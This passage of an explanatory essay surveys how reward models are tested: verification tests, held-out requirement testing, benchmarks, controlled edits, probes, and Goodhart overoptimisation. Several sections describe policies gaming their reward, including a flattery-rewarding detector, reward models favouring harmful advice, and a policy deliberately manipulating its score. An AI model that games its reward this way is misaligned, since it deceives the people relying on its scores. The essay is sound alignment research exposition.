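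Neither change shows how much raters care, which we would need to know in the Pell Grant example. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. A low-income student would click on the Pell Grant answer at once, while a well-off one might hesitate. The paper proves that choices and response times together reveal the average strength of preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If well-off students decided faster because their threshold was lower, the method would overestimate how much they cared. Standard preference datasets don't include response times yet,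 and the real data in the paper comes from an earlier experiment in which people chose between rewards now and later.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to have every type of user label every comparison and then train only on the unanimous ones. This still takes minority preferences into account if raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise. If one type prefers A by 1.5 points and another prefers B by 0.5, they will agree on A about 31% of the time and on B about 11%. The ratio is 2.7, which is what a combined gap of 1 point (1.5 − 0.5) implies. The other 58% of comparisons are discarded. With ten types that were all nearly undecided, only about 1 comparison in 500 would be unanimous. The designers would also have to know what the types were.

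### A driver's test for values

Checking a reward function can take far less information than learning one, because the tester needs only a yes or no. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short test, like a driving test, that a person could give to any robot. They call a robot aligned if it always takes the best available action according to the person's reward function.

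The robot's own reward function doesn't have to match the person's number for number, since doubling every reward changes nothing about what is best. It only has to belong to the *aligned reward set*:

ARS(R) = {R′ : OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)}

Here R is the person's reward function, R′ is the robot's, and OPT gives all the policies that are optimal for a reward function. Every policy that is optimal for the robot must therefore also be optimal for the person. One such policy isn't enough, because if the robot's reward is zero for every outcome, then all policies are optimal for it, including both the best and the worst for the person.

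Brown and colleagues assume that the person's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. In one of their examples, a robot crosses an island made of squares, and the person's weights are 50 for the green goal, −1 for white ground and −50 for blue water. Two questions are enough for an exact test: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water.

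The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask about. In general, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of results that one action can have:

| What the robot reveals | Questions needed | Island, if each move has one result |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward for chosen situations | At most k | 3 |
| How much reward it expects from situations and actions | At most k(d + 1) | 6 |
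| Which of two courses of action it prefers | Grows logarithmically with the precision required | 2 |

A tester who can only watch what the robot does cannot verify exact alignment with any finite number of observations, because a robot that sometimes acts at random might happen to choose well every time. A robot that makes the wrong choice 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 choices.

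Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments needs only two to check a robot, within a chosen tolerance, for every environment that has the same situations and the same rewards for them. The two environments offer the robot gambles. The tester first rescales the person's rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose that some situation scores 0.6 and the tolerance works out at 0.05. In one environment, a robot in that situation should stay there rather than take a 55% chance of the best situation and a 45% chance of the worst. In the other, the chance of the best situation is 65%, and the robot should gamble. A robot that makes both choices must value the situation at between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two environments test every situation this way.

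The figure of two environments is a little misleading, because the tester needs the robot's choice in every situation in each environment. With a million situations, that is about two million choices. The tester also needs to know the person's score for each of them, and someone who could supply those scores for friendliness would have little need for a learned detector.

The exact tests also assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action for some fixed reward function, and that its answers reflect that function. Policies trained against today's detectors fall short of this. After the *Autorubric* training run, for example, most responses still missed something the judge would have rewarded. Testing the detector itself avoids part of this problem, because anyone who has the detector can read its scores directly.

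The other assumption, shared features, is harder to meet. A typical reward model's score is already a weighted sum of the numbers its network computes, so the detector has the right form. But the person's idea of friendliness would also have to be a weighted sum of those numbers. If the numbers don't distinguish honesty from flattery, no set of weights can favor honesty over flattery. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that robots can learn to ask for missing ones, and that an approximate match may still be useful.

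They also tried approximate tests in a driving simulator, where the tester learned a person's values by asking about pairs of routes. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy reached 72%.

### Testing on requirements held back from training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, published in October, do without a single reward function for the person. Their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, breaks up what the designers intend into many narrow requirements, each with a set of cases, a way of measuring errors on them, and a limit on the average error. A requirement for a friendliness detector might be that, when a business plan contains an arithmetic error, it scores praise above a correction no more than 5% of the time.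 (They call requirements "proxies", in a different sense from features like length.)

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones. Aligned-PAC applies the same idea to requirements. Developers train on some requirements, hold others back, and check whether success carries over to those. Each requirement also has a separate limit, so that strength on one can't hide weakness on another. In one driving example, a model that imitates people slightly better on wide roads can have a better overall score than one that is much safer in rare emergencies.

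To measure failure, they take the amount by which the average error on each requirement exceeds its limit, square it, and average over requirements:

R = average of max(error − limit, 0)²

The *misalignment gap* is R over all requirements minus R over the training requirements. A large gap means success in training was misleading. A small gap is reassuring only if R over the training requirements is also small, since a detector that fails everywhere has no gap.

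Their Theorem 1 gives the amount of testing that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more:

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each (both rounded up)

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, N is 8 × ln(80) / 0.01, or 3,506 fresh requirements, and k is 10. The testers also have to estimate R on the training requirements, so they draw from those at random 3,506 times, with repeats allowed, and use 10 fresh examples for each draw. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Sampling only some of the requirements can put each estimate of R off by 0.025, and judging each requirement on 10 examples can add another 0.025. Each estimate can therefore be off by 0.05, and the difference between the two by 0.1.

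An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds, because R squares the violations. A detector that satisfied every training requirement but exceeded the limit on every new one by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, within the error the guarantee allows. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 70 million examples with the same method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient method, which checks most requirements roughly and a few carefully. When the error shrinks to a tenth, the number of examples it needs grows a hundredfold rather than a thousandfold, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

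Another of their theorems is probably more useful to somebody with a detector to check. It covers a test of whether the detector passes every requirement in a random sample, with no need to estimate the gap. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples in all, a detector whose error exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 10% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good detectors can fail too, because if a detector's true error is exactly at the limit on some requirement, its measured error will often be above the limit by chance.

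These guarantees hold for a system that the developers finalized before the test. If they repair the detector after seeing its failures, they need new requirements to check the repair. A separate proof shows that passing a fixed test set cannot establish that a bias is gone. The guarantees also cover only the cases that each requirement specifies. A detector could pass on answers that people and current models write, and then score a newly trained policy's answers inaccurately. Developers could instead test the detector on the new policy's answers, but only after training that policy.

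Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that provably satisfies all the training requirements, by repeatedly training a model with more weight on the requirements that are going badly. With 100 requirements and an average margin of 0.1 at each step, their bound requires training a model about 24,000 times. The method also assumes that some model can satisfy every requirement with room to spare. There might be no such model if one requirement came from students who want to hear about the Pell Grant and another from students who don't. It is still an open question how many training requirements are enough for success to carry over to new ones.

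The most important assumption for friendliness is that testers can draw requirements at random from everything the designers intend. A theorem can assume this, but in practice nobody has a list of everything that friendliness requires. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements, and that many near-duplicates could leave important parts of a task untested. They suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the system it is testing. If neither the designers nor the generated requirements distinguished honesty from flattery, a detector that rewarded flattery could meet every requirement.

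Suppose the sampling leaves out 20% of what the designers care about, and the detector passes the 60-requirement test. Even if the test's guarantee holds, up to 10% of the covered requirements and all of the missing ones could be badly violated, which is 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28% of the total. The testers can't estimate the 20% from their sample, because the sample contains nothing from the part they left out.

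## Testing a finished detector with benchmarks, controlled edits and probes

People test a finished detector on the cases they have, because nobody can draw test cases at random from everything that friendliness requires. These cases are usually pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled. A fixed set of cases like this is an *audit distribution*. Testing a detector on it takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy first, but the result applies only to the cases in the set.

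### Accuracy and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which the detector scores the better answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes it as the main way people evaluate reward models. The pairs must be *held out*, meaning the detector never trained on them. Random guessing scores 50%, and the highest achievable accuracy can be well below 100% because raters disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used Anthropic dataset.

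Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, but *calibration* takes this into account. A Bradley-Terry detector is well calibrated if raters choose an answer about 80% of the time when the detector predicts 80%. For example, if a detector scores the two answers 1.5 points apart in each of 100 pairs, it predicts 82% every time, which is correct if raters prefer the higher-scoring answer in 82 of them. Doubling all its scores changes no rankings, so accuracy stays at 82%. But the scores are now 3 points apart, so the detector predicts 95% and is overconfident by 13 percentage points. Calibration is usually summarized by *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into bands and averages the difference between the predicted and actual shares.

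Doubling the scores would also change training, because it has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model.

Both measures take the labels as given, so a detector that predicts exactly how often raters fall for flattery is perfectly calibrated.

### What the benchmarks contain

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. The best detectors now score around 95% on it, so their scores are hard to tell apart.

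*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In most of the test, the detector picks one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A detector that ranks the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time would score about 73% if its mistakes were independent. The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

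A sixth part, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good detector should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the right answers. This is a check on the size of score differences, which plain accuracy leaves out. (The labels aren't all beyond dispute. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on each label, so a mistake that both made would count as correct.)

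Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether a detector can see past presentation. Each question has a right and a wrong answer that differ in a small detail, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. This gives nine comparisons. In the three "easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists accuracy in each setting for a range of detectors, including these:

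| Detector | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first detector does worse than chance when the wrong answer looks better. The last one, from a newer series, is much less affected by style, but its score still drops 22 points from the easy setting to the hard one.

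Wang and colleagues compared about 20 detectors on several benchmarks in September 2026. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was well ahead, with 78.2% on RewardBench 2, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 70.6% on a large set of human preferences. It averaged 76.9%, while all the others averaged between 60% and 69%. Malik and colleagues report a top score of 84.1% on RewardBench 2 for a related model, but that relative scored only 66.3% on exact instructions. The general-purpose language models in these two comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do as judges.

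A good average score can also hide a serious failure. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies reward models that have become broadly misaligned. Two of them, built on Llama, scored harmful advice above good advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs. Their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and were still higher than that of an unmodified detector built on Qwen, so a team choosing between them by average score would have picked a detector that rewards harmful advice.

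### Whether a high score predicts a good policy

Somebody choosing a detector mostly wants to know what kind of policy it will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether a detector's accuracy predicts this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They needed a true reward to measure policies against, so they made artificial ones by training ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect detectors, giving 90 combinations.

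They then optimised a policy against each detector in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the detector picks the one with the highest score. In PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy itself changes. (They left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.) They measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

share of improvement kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

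J is a policy's average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the detector, and π* is one optimised against the true reward. If J is 1.0 for π₀, 2.2 for π and 3.0 for π*, optimising against the detector gained 1.2 of a possible 2 points, or 60%.

More accurate detectors tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But detectors with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality. Calibration barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This makes sense for best-of-n, because picking the top answer depends only on the order of the scores.

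For PPO, the test pairs that predicted best compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training leads the policy to give mostly good answers. Ranking five answers per question instead of two also improved prediction slightly.

Wen and colleagues analyze the simplest case, where the detector's score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. Accuracy then determines how much the true reward rises with the score. At 80% accuracy, each extra point of score corresponds to about 0.65 points of true reward on average, and at 90% it corresponds to about 0.90. Their detectors didn't all follow this pattern, even though flipping labels at random is about as close to pure noise as a detector's errors are likely to get. A detector that rewards flattery consistently errs in the same direction, and a policy can learn to produce those errors. I therefore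 expect accuracy to be less predictive in practice than it was here.

Malik and colleagues ran a similar check with real detectors. Across 113 of them, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-16 sampling. The scores predicted PPO results less well. Among 17 detectors, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, except that some high scorers produced much worse ones. These detectors were built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Wen and colleagues couldn't have seen this effect, because all their detectors and policies started from the same Llama model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring detector instead of using the detector itself.

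*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top detectors at the time, those that scored higher on the original benchmark tended to produce worse policies when used for training. Malik and colleagues' experiments also judged policies mostly on mathematics, coding, factual questions and following instructions. The 0.87 is therefore weak evidence about friendliness.

### Lessons from an older field

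People who build translation and summarisation systems have used automatic metrics to score text for over twenty years. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as these metrics, and that researchers keep repeating mistakes because the two fields ignore each other. Citations from one field to the other make up less than 10% of the total.

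Gehrmann took the difficult translation pairs from a reward-model benchmark and gave them to CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters. CometKiwi picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, and from English into German 68% of the time, compared with 61%. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, scoring 59% against GPT-4o's 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The result supports trying specialised metrics before building something new, but not replacing large models with them.

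In a second experiment, language models judged whether summaries were faithful to the original article. Two reasoning models agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters had agreed on 73%. But the best language model's judgments correlated at only 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained for the task. The two models probably relied on the same features of the text, so their agreement is little evidence of convergent validity.

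Gehrmann also questions whether general benchmarks can rank detectors at all. Whether a refusal is good depends on the product's purpose and its owner's policies. The same problem arises if one team wants momentary approval and another wants considered judgement.

### Other datasets and other raters

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its quirks. A harder test uses pairs that somebody else collected. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test on *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The team trained a small detector on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger detector on those labels. They then tested the larger detector on held-out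 pairs from the same dataset and on two other datasets meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

On familiar data, the larger detectors with ordinary training fell 1.01 points short of a ceiling set by training on the original labels. On the other datasets, they fell 6.37 points short. The small model's mistakes account for only 1.15 points of that 6.37-point loss, so most of it would have happened with the original labels too.

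Le and colleagues reduced the loss by penalising the larger detector for moving its internal representations away from those of the language model it started as. In one case, this raised its lead over the small detector on an unfamiliar dataset from 1.46 to 8.19 points. In another, the larger detector still trailed the small one by 2.61 points.

Because the datasets differ in their questions, answers and instructions to annotators, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the detector learned the quirks of its training data or that the two groups of annotators meant different things by "helpful". In the second case, no detector could match both groups' labels.

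In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for the quirks directly. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it 5 times. Suppose a detector gives the rater's choice an average probability of 0.9 when it has trained on the pair and 0.4 when it hasn't. The difference of 0.5 measures how far it memorised that pair, because what it learned from the other pairs led it to favour the response the rater rejected.

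The answers in PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president, come from 21 chat models, and the model that wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The detectors had learned to favour the style of the popular models, and had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred an unpopular model's answer. In the second dataset, the detectors did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people asked about similar topics in equally good English, but nearly all came from a second wave of recruitment. In both datasets, the detectors also relied on length and compliance when judging unfamiliar pairs.

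These associations may not be causal. The features explained only 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out trials. But the associations suggest why ordinary held-out accuracy can overstate how well a detector works. A random sample of PRISM contains answers from the same 21 models, so a detector that recognises their styles will do well on the test even if it doesn't track friendliness. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole models or whole groups of users instead.

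In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 detectors on social questions that standard benchmarks mostly omit. Among the 24 with published RewardBench scores, detectors with higher scores tended to judge safety and morality better (a correlation of 0.80), but the scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of a detector's gender bias (-0.09).

One test pairs a stereotypical sentence with one that goes against the stereotype. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the second sentence higher in 49% of pairs overall, which looks neutral only because opposite biases on different subjects nearly cancelled out. It did so in 36% of pairs about gender, 42% about professions, 57% about race and 60% about religion.

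Their results also depended heavily on the prompt. INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the five detectors they studied closely, picked the acceptable action in only 39% of everyday moral comparisons. The figure rose to 99.6% when the prompt specified the kind of action wanted, so a low score may reflect an unclear prompt.

### Changing one feature at a time

A *controlled edit* changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, tone or flattery, and keeps everything else the same. The change in score shows how much that feature affects the detector's output.

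Take the would-be restaurant owner whose business plan contains an arithmetic error. The scores below are invented:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Points out the error | 1.2 |
| "What a brilliant plan!", then points out the error | 1.9 |
| "I read your plan.", then points out the error | 1.5 |
| Misses the error | 0.9 |
| "What a brilliant plan!", then misses the error | 1.6 |

The praise adds 0.7 points, but it also makes the reply a sentence longer. A neutral opening with the same number of words adds 0.3, so about 0.4 points come from the praise itself. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 0.4-point difference means the detector predicts that 60% of raters would choose the flattering opening over the neutral one. This matters because a reply that praises the plan but misses its error scores higher than one that plainly points the error out (last row).

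Even this edit changes more than flattery. The plan loses money, so the praise is false and makes the reply less honest. The praise also contradicts the rest of the reply, and the exclamation mark changes the tone. To separate flattery from dishonesty, the tester would need a second plan that really is brilliant. Length is just as hard to change on its own, because extra words either add information, which changes the content, or add none, which makes the answer worse. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also change other things without the tester noticing.

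Even an edit as small as swapping a pronoun can require other changes to a sentence. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used sentences about people in various occupations and changed only the gender. The Skywork detector scored the male version higher than the female one in 73% of pairs. But when they changed "she" or "he" to "they", the verb also had to change from "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. In the comparisons with female versions, the detectors scored those pairs differently from the rest. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence reduced the share of pairs in which the Skywork detector scored the male version higher from 73% to 61%.

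A detector that shows little bias on one kind of edit can still show the same bias on another. Another detector, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, but it scored the stereotypical sentence higher in two-thirds of the gender pairs in the stereotype test.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses edits that should not change a detector's ranking. The experimenters took pairs of answers that a detector had ranked correctly, added a phrase like "Warning: This response may be harmful" to the better answer, and added "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. Anyone who reads both answers learns nothing from these phrases, so if the ranking flips, the detector is at fault. Edits that add flattery are harder to interpret because some praise is friendly. The tester has to decide how much praise should count, or at least ask people to compare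 the same two replies. Otherwise, a 0.4-point change in the score shows that the detector responds to praise but doesn't show whether it responds too much.

### Searching for extreme scores

Edits test features that somebody already suspects. The simplest way to look for others is to score a large collection of answers and read those with the highest and lowest scores. For very short answers, the search can be complete. A detector built on Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 words and word fragments, so a tester can score every one of them as an answer to "What should people care about most?" There are about 16 billion possible pairs, so any search among longer answers has to be selective.

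If a search finds nonsense with a very high score, the detector has a flaw. A failed search doesn't rule out a flaw, because the search may have been too weak. Training a policy against the detector is a much longer search for high-scoring outputs, so it may find nonsense that the first search missed.

### What detectors inherit and how they read wording

A reward model starts with the concepts and associations of its base model. Malik and colleagues found that the base model mattered more than the preference data for some subjects. In mathematics, for example, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat reward models ten times larger built on Llama.

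There is some evidence that detectors inherit values from their base models too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that detectors with higher benchmark scores were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes. But among detectors built on the same family of base models, the correlation disappeared (-0.06 and -0.01). The family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did. This doesn't prove inheritance, because families also differ in age, size and the preference data developers used with them.

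The way engineers read a score out of the language model matters as well. An ordinary reward model, with its final layer for the score, is *explicit*. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer, and its score comes from how likely the language model is to write the answer:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is that probability before training, and β is a fixed scale. If training makes an answer twice as likely, its reward is 0.69β.

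Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same data. The implicit ones were generally less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The difference comes from how each kind learns. Training an explicit reward model changes the scores of answers with similar internal representations, which often have similar meanings, while training an implicit one changes the probability of particular words. Raising an implicit model's reward for "the restaurant will lose money" may therefore not raise its reward for "the business would run at a loss", and can even lower it. Razin and colleagues proved that implicit reward models don't need to learn to write good answers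 in order to recognise them, which had been a rival explanation for why they struggle. In one experiment, implicit reward models recognised correct solutions to a puzzle about routes through a network 99.3% of the time but couldn't write any.

### Finding a concept inside a detector

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to identify a concept from a detector's internal numbers. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench from six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each detector, took the numbers that its final layer would normally turn into a score, and trained a probe on them using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers per task. If the probe can classify new answers, those numbers must contain information about the concept.

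On the easier version, the best detector built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%. The plain Llama 3.1 8B chat model averaged 75.2% without any detector training, so most of what the probes found was already present without that training. On harmlessness, one detector with 13 billion parameters scored 54.5%, while a chat model of the same size scored 78.1%. Some of the other high scores look suspicious. Five detectors scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if the probes had given the most common label every time.

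The chat model's result also shows that finding a concept doesn't prove it affects a reward score, since the model has a concept of harmlessness but no reward score. A real detector can also contain a concept that doesn't affect its score. Suppose its internal numbers are just one for honesty and one for flattery, and the final layer multiplies honesty by 0 and flattery by 2. An honest, unflattering reply has the numbers (1, 0) and scores 0, while a dishonest, flattering one has (0, 1) and scores 2. A probe could identify honest replies perfectly, even though honesty wouldn't affect the score. Real detectors have thousands of these numbers, so they can hold a lot of information that the score never uses.

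Huo and colleagues also propose a way to see which qualities a detector relies on. They group answers with similar internal numbers for each quality, then measure how close a new answer is to the centre of each group. But this measure has the same weakness as a probe, because it uses all the numbers and the final layer may ignore most of them.

A better test is to change the concept inside the detector and see whether the score moves. In the example, raising the honesty number from 0 to 1 leaves the score unchanged, and raising the flattery number adds 2 points. Verhoeven and colleagues say their own findings would need interventions of this kind before anyone could call them causal. The intervention, like an edit to the text, must change only the intended concept. If honest answers in the probe's training data were nearly always flattering, what the probe identifies as honesty may be partly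 flattery, and changing it would move the score because of the flattery.

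## What happens when a system is trained to please the detector

Training a policy against a detector can turn a mistake that was too rare to affect any benchmark into the policy's usual behaviour.

Suppose a policy can answer a request in 1,000 equally likely ways. The detector scores 999 of these outputs correctly but gives the last one, which is worthless, the highest score of all. Only 0.2% of the possible pairs of outputs include the bad one, so the detector's accuracy is at least 99.8%. If the detector then picks the best of n samples, it will choose the bad output whenever the samples include it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^n:

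| Samples (n) | Chance of choosing the bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Somebody who checked the detector on 100 random outputs would have a 90% chance of never seeing the problem.

### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

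In the *regressional* version, the score is the true reward plus random noise, as in the simple case Wen and colleagues analysed. Selecting for high scores partly selects for high noise, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the score.

In the *causal* version, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

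The *extremal* version is the most worrying for a reward detector. A relationship that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones, and optimisation pushes the system towards those extremes. For example, longer answers might really be better throughout the training data, where none exceeds a page, but much worse at ten pages. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are another extremal case.

In the *adversarial* version, a policy deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this.

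### Tracking both scores

An experimenter who wants to observe Goodhart's law needs to know the true reward of everything the policy produces. Human ratings are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while also tracking the gold model's scores.

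The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This pattern is called *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each output than the old one did, averaged over the new policy's outputs. α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the detector's errors outweigh that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5.

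Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score peaked higher when the detector was larger and trained on more comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to extremal errors, because simple regressional errors would only slow the rise.

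Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

But an imperfect detector doesn't always cause a decline. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every score does no harm to best-of-n sampling. Errors do damage when they affect the outputs that optimisation favours.

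### How much data and accuracy help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. Their theory implies that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises this limit, but very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

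The experiments tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and detectors of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several tests. The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one, so the formula may not hold for ordinary reinforcement learning.

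Training with a more accurate detector can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges answered at once, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with a gold model more often on stories written by people, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the gold model.

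The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not have been the cause. In a separate test of reasoning judges alone, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%, so choosing between them by accuracy would have led to the worse policy.

### The penalty for straying

The usual protection is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With it, training maximises

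average detector score − β × KL divergence

This β is the strength of the penalty, not the β in the overoptimisation formulas. The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the 999 good ones all score 0 and β is 1. The trained policy will produce the bad output 13% of the time if it scores 5, and 96% of the time if it scores 10. Doubling β reduces the 96% to 13%, but it also weakens the effect of every score difference the detector gets right.

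How well the penalty works therefore depends on how extreme the detector's errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, which become rare only slowly as they get larger. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain piece of nonsense once in a million answers, and the detector gives it a score of 1,000. A new policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence while being no better than the starting policy. Training might not find these policies, but the penalty wouldn't stop it from finding them.

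More reassuringly, they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. The independence assumption is harder to accept, because a detector that overrates flattery makes its largest errors on flattering answers, which may also be the least honest ones.

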